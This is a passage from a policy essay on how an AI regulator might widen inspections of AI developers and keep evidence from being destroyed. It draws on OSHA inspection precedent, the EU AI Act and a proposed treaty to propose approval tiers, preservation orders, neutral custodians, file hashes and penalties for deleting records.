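OSHA traditionally decided for itself whether to widen an inspection. According to the National Safety Council's *A Blow to OSHA Enforcement*, an inspector who saw other hazards, or noticed other injuries in the site's logs, could expand a partial inspection with the approval of the agency's Area Office. This could be quick, but it let the agency judge its own evidence. In *Mar-Jac*, the courts found that OSHA had inferred too much from such logs.

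*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that in the EU, the people with the most relevant expertise may not have the power to decide on access, because the scientific panel can only raise concerns. The Commission decides on access and also runs the investigation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The country being inspected would then have 24 hours to grant access, and both it and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The 24-hour limit could suit an AI regulator, but the consensus rule would not, because one reluctant member could block an inspection. A developer with a say over the inspectors could also delay it.

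The level of approval needed to expand an inspection could depend on how much the expansion would expose. A senior official outside the inspection team could decide within 24 hours whether to open more test records on the same subject. A judge or independent officer could have three working days to decide whether to allow access to weights, entry to another site or inspection of a new subject. The judge or officer would need a technical adviser who worked for neither side, since few judges can tell from a cluster log whether a job crashed or someone stopped it. American officials would need a warrant anyway if the developer refused them entry.

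BSA asked for an independent procedural arbiter, as in competition cases, to protect the rights of developers facing fines. The EU could adapt this idea by having the arbiter also rule on disputed expansions of access. Developers would then have a quicker remedy than a full court case, and the Commission would not be the only judge of its own request.

### Objections without extra time to destroy evidence

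Trinity's objections delayed OSHA's inspections for months, and an AI developer could delete many logs in that time. But developers need a real chance to object, because they cannot take back secrets that inspectors have already seen.

A statute could deal with both problems by letting officials order preservation immediately and read disputed records later. The order could cover more than the inspection. For the unfinished test, it might cover the logs and approvals of every dangerous-capability test, related messages, and the checkpoints of the model in the complaint. Keeping these files would take up some of the developer's storage but reveal nothing to officials. Officials should issue the order before any discussion of scope, including the "structured dialogue" that BSA wants before every request for access to a model.

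Within 24 hours, the developer would place an encrypted copy of the logs, approvals and messages with a neutral custodian. It would also give officials a hash of each file so they could detect later changes. The weights would stay on the developer's own computers. If the developer rented a cluster, the cluster's owner would receive a separate order to keep its usage records. Officials could later compare these with the developer's copy, which would be important because a hash cannot reveal changes made before it was created.

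The developer could then have three working days to object to specific records, and the judge or independent officer would have three more to rule. Inspectors could keep reviewing undisputed material while they waited. If the developer objected only to sharing test outputs, for example, inspectors could still read the start times and approvals. A late ruling should not automatically give inspectors access to the disputed files, because the developer might not be responsible for the delay, but the preservation order would stay in force until the ruling and any appeal.

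An objection in good faith should not count as evidence of a wider fault, or developers would be afraid to defend legitimate secrets. Deleting files after receiving the order should have serious consequences. A tribunal could presume that the missing records would have confirmed the suspected violation, unless the developer proved that the loss was accidental. The fine for deletion would also have to exceed the fine for the violation itself, or a developer might find it cheaper to erase the records.
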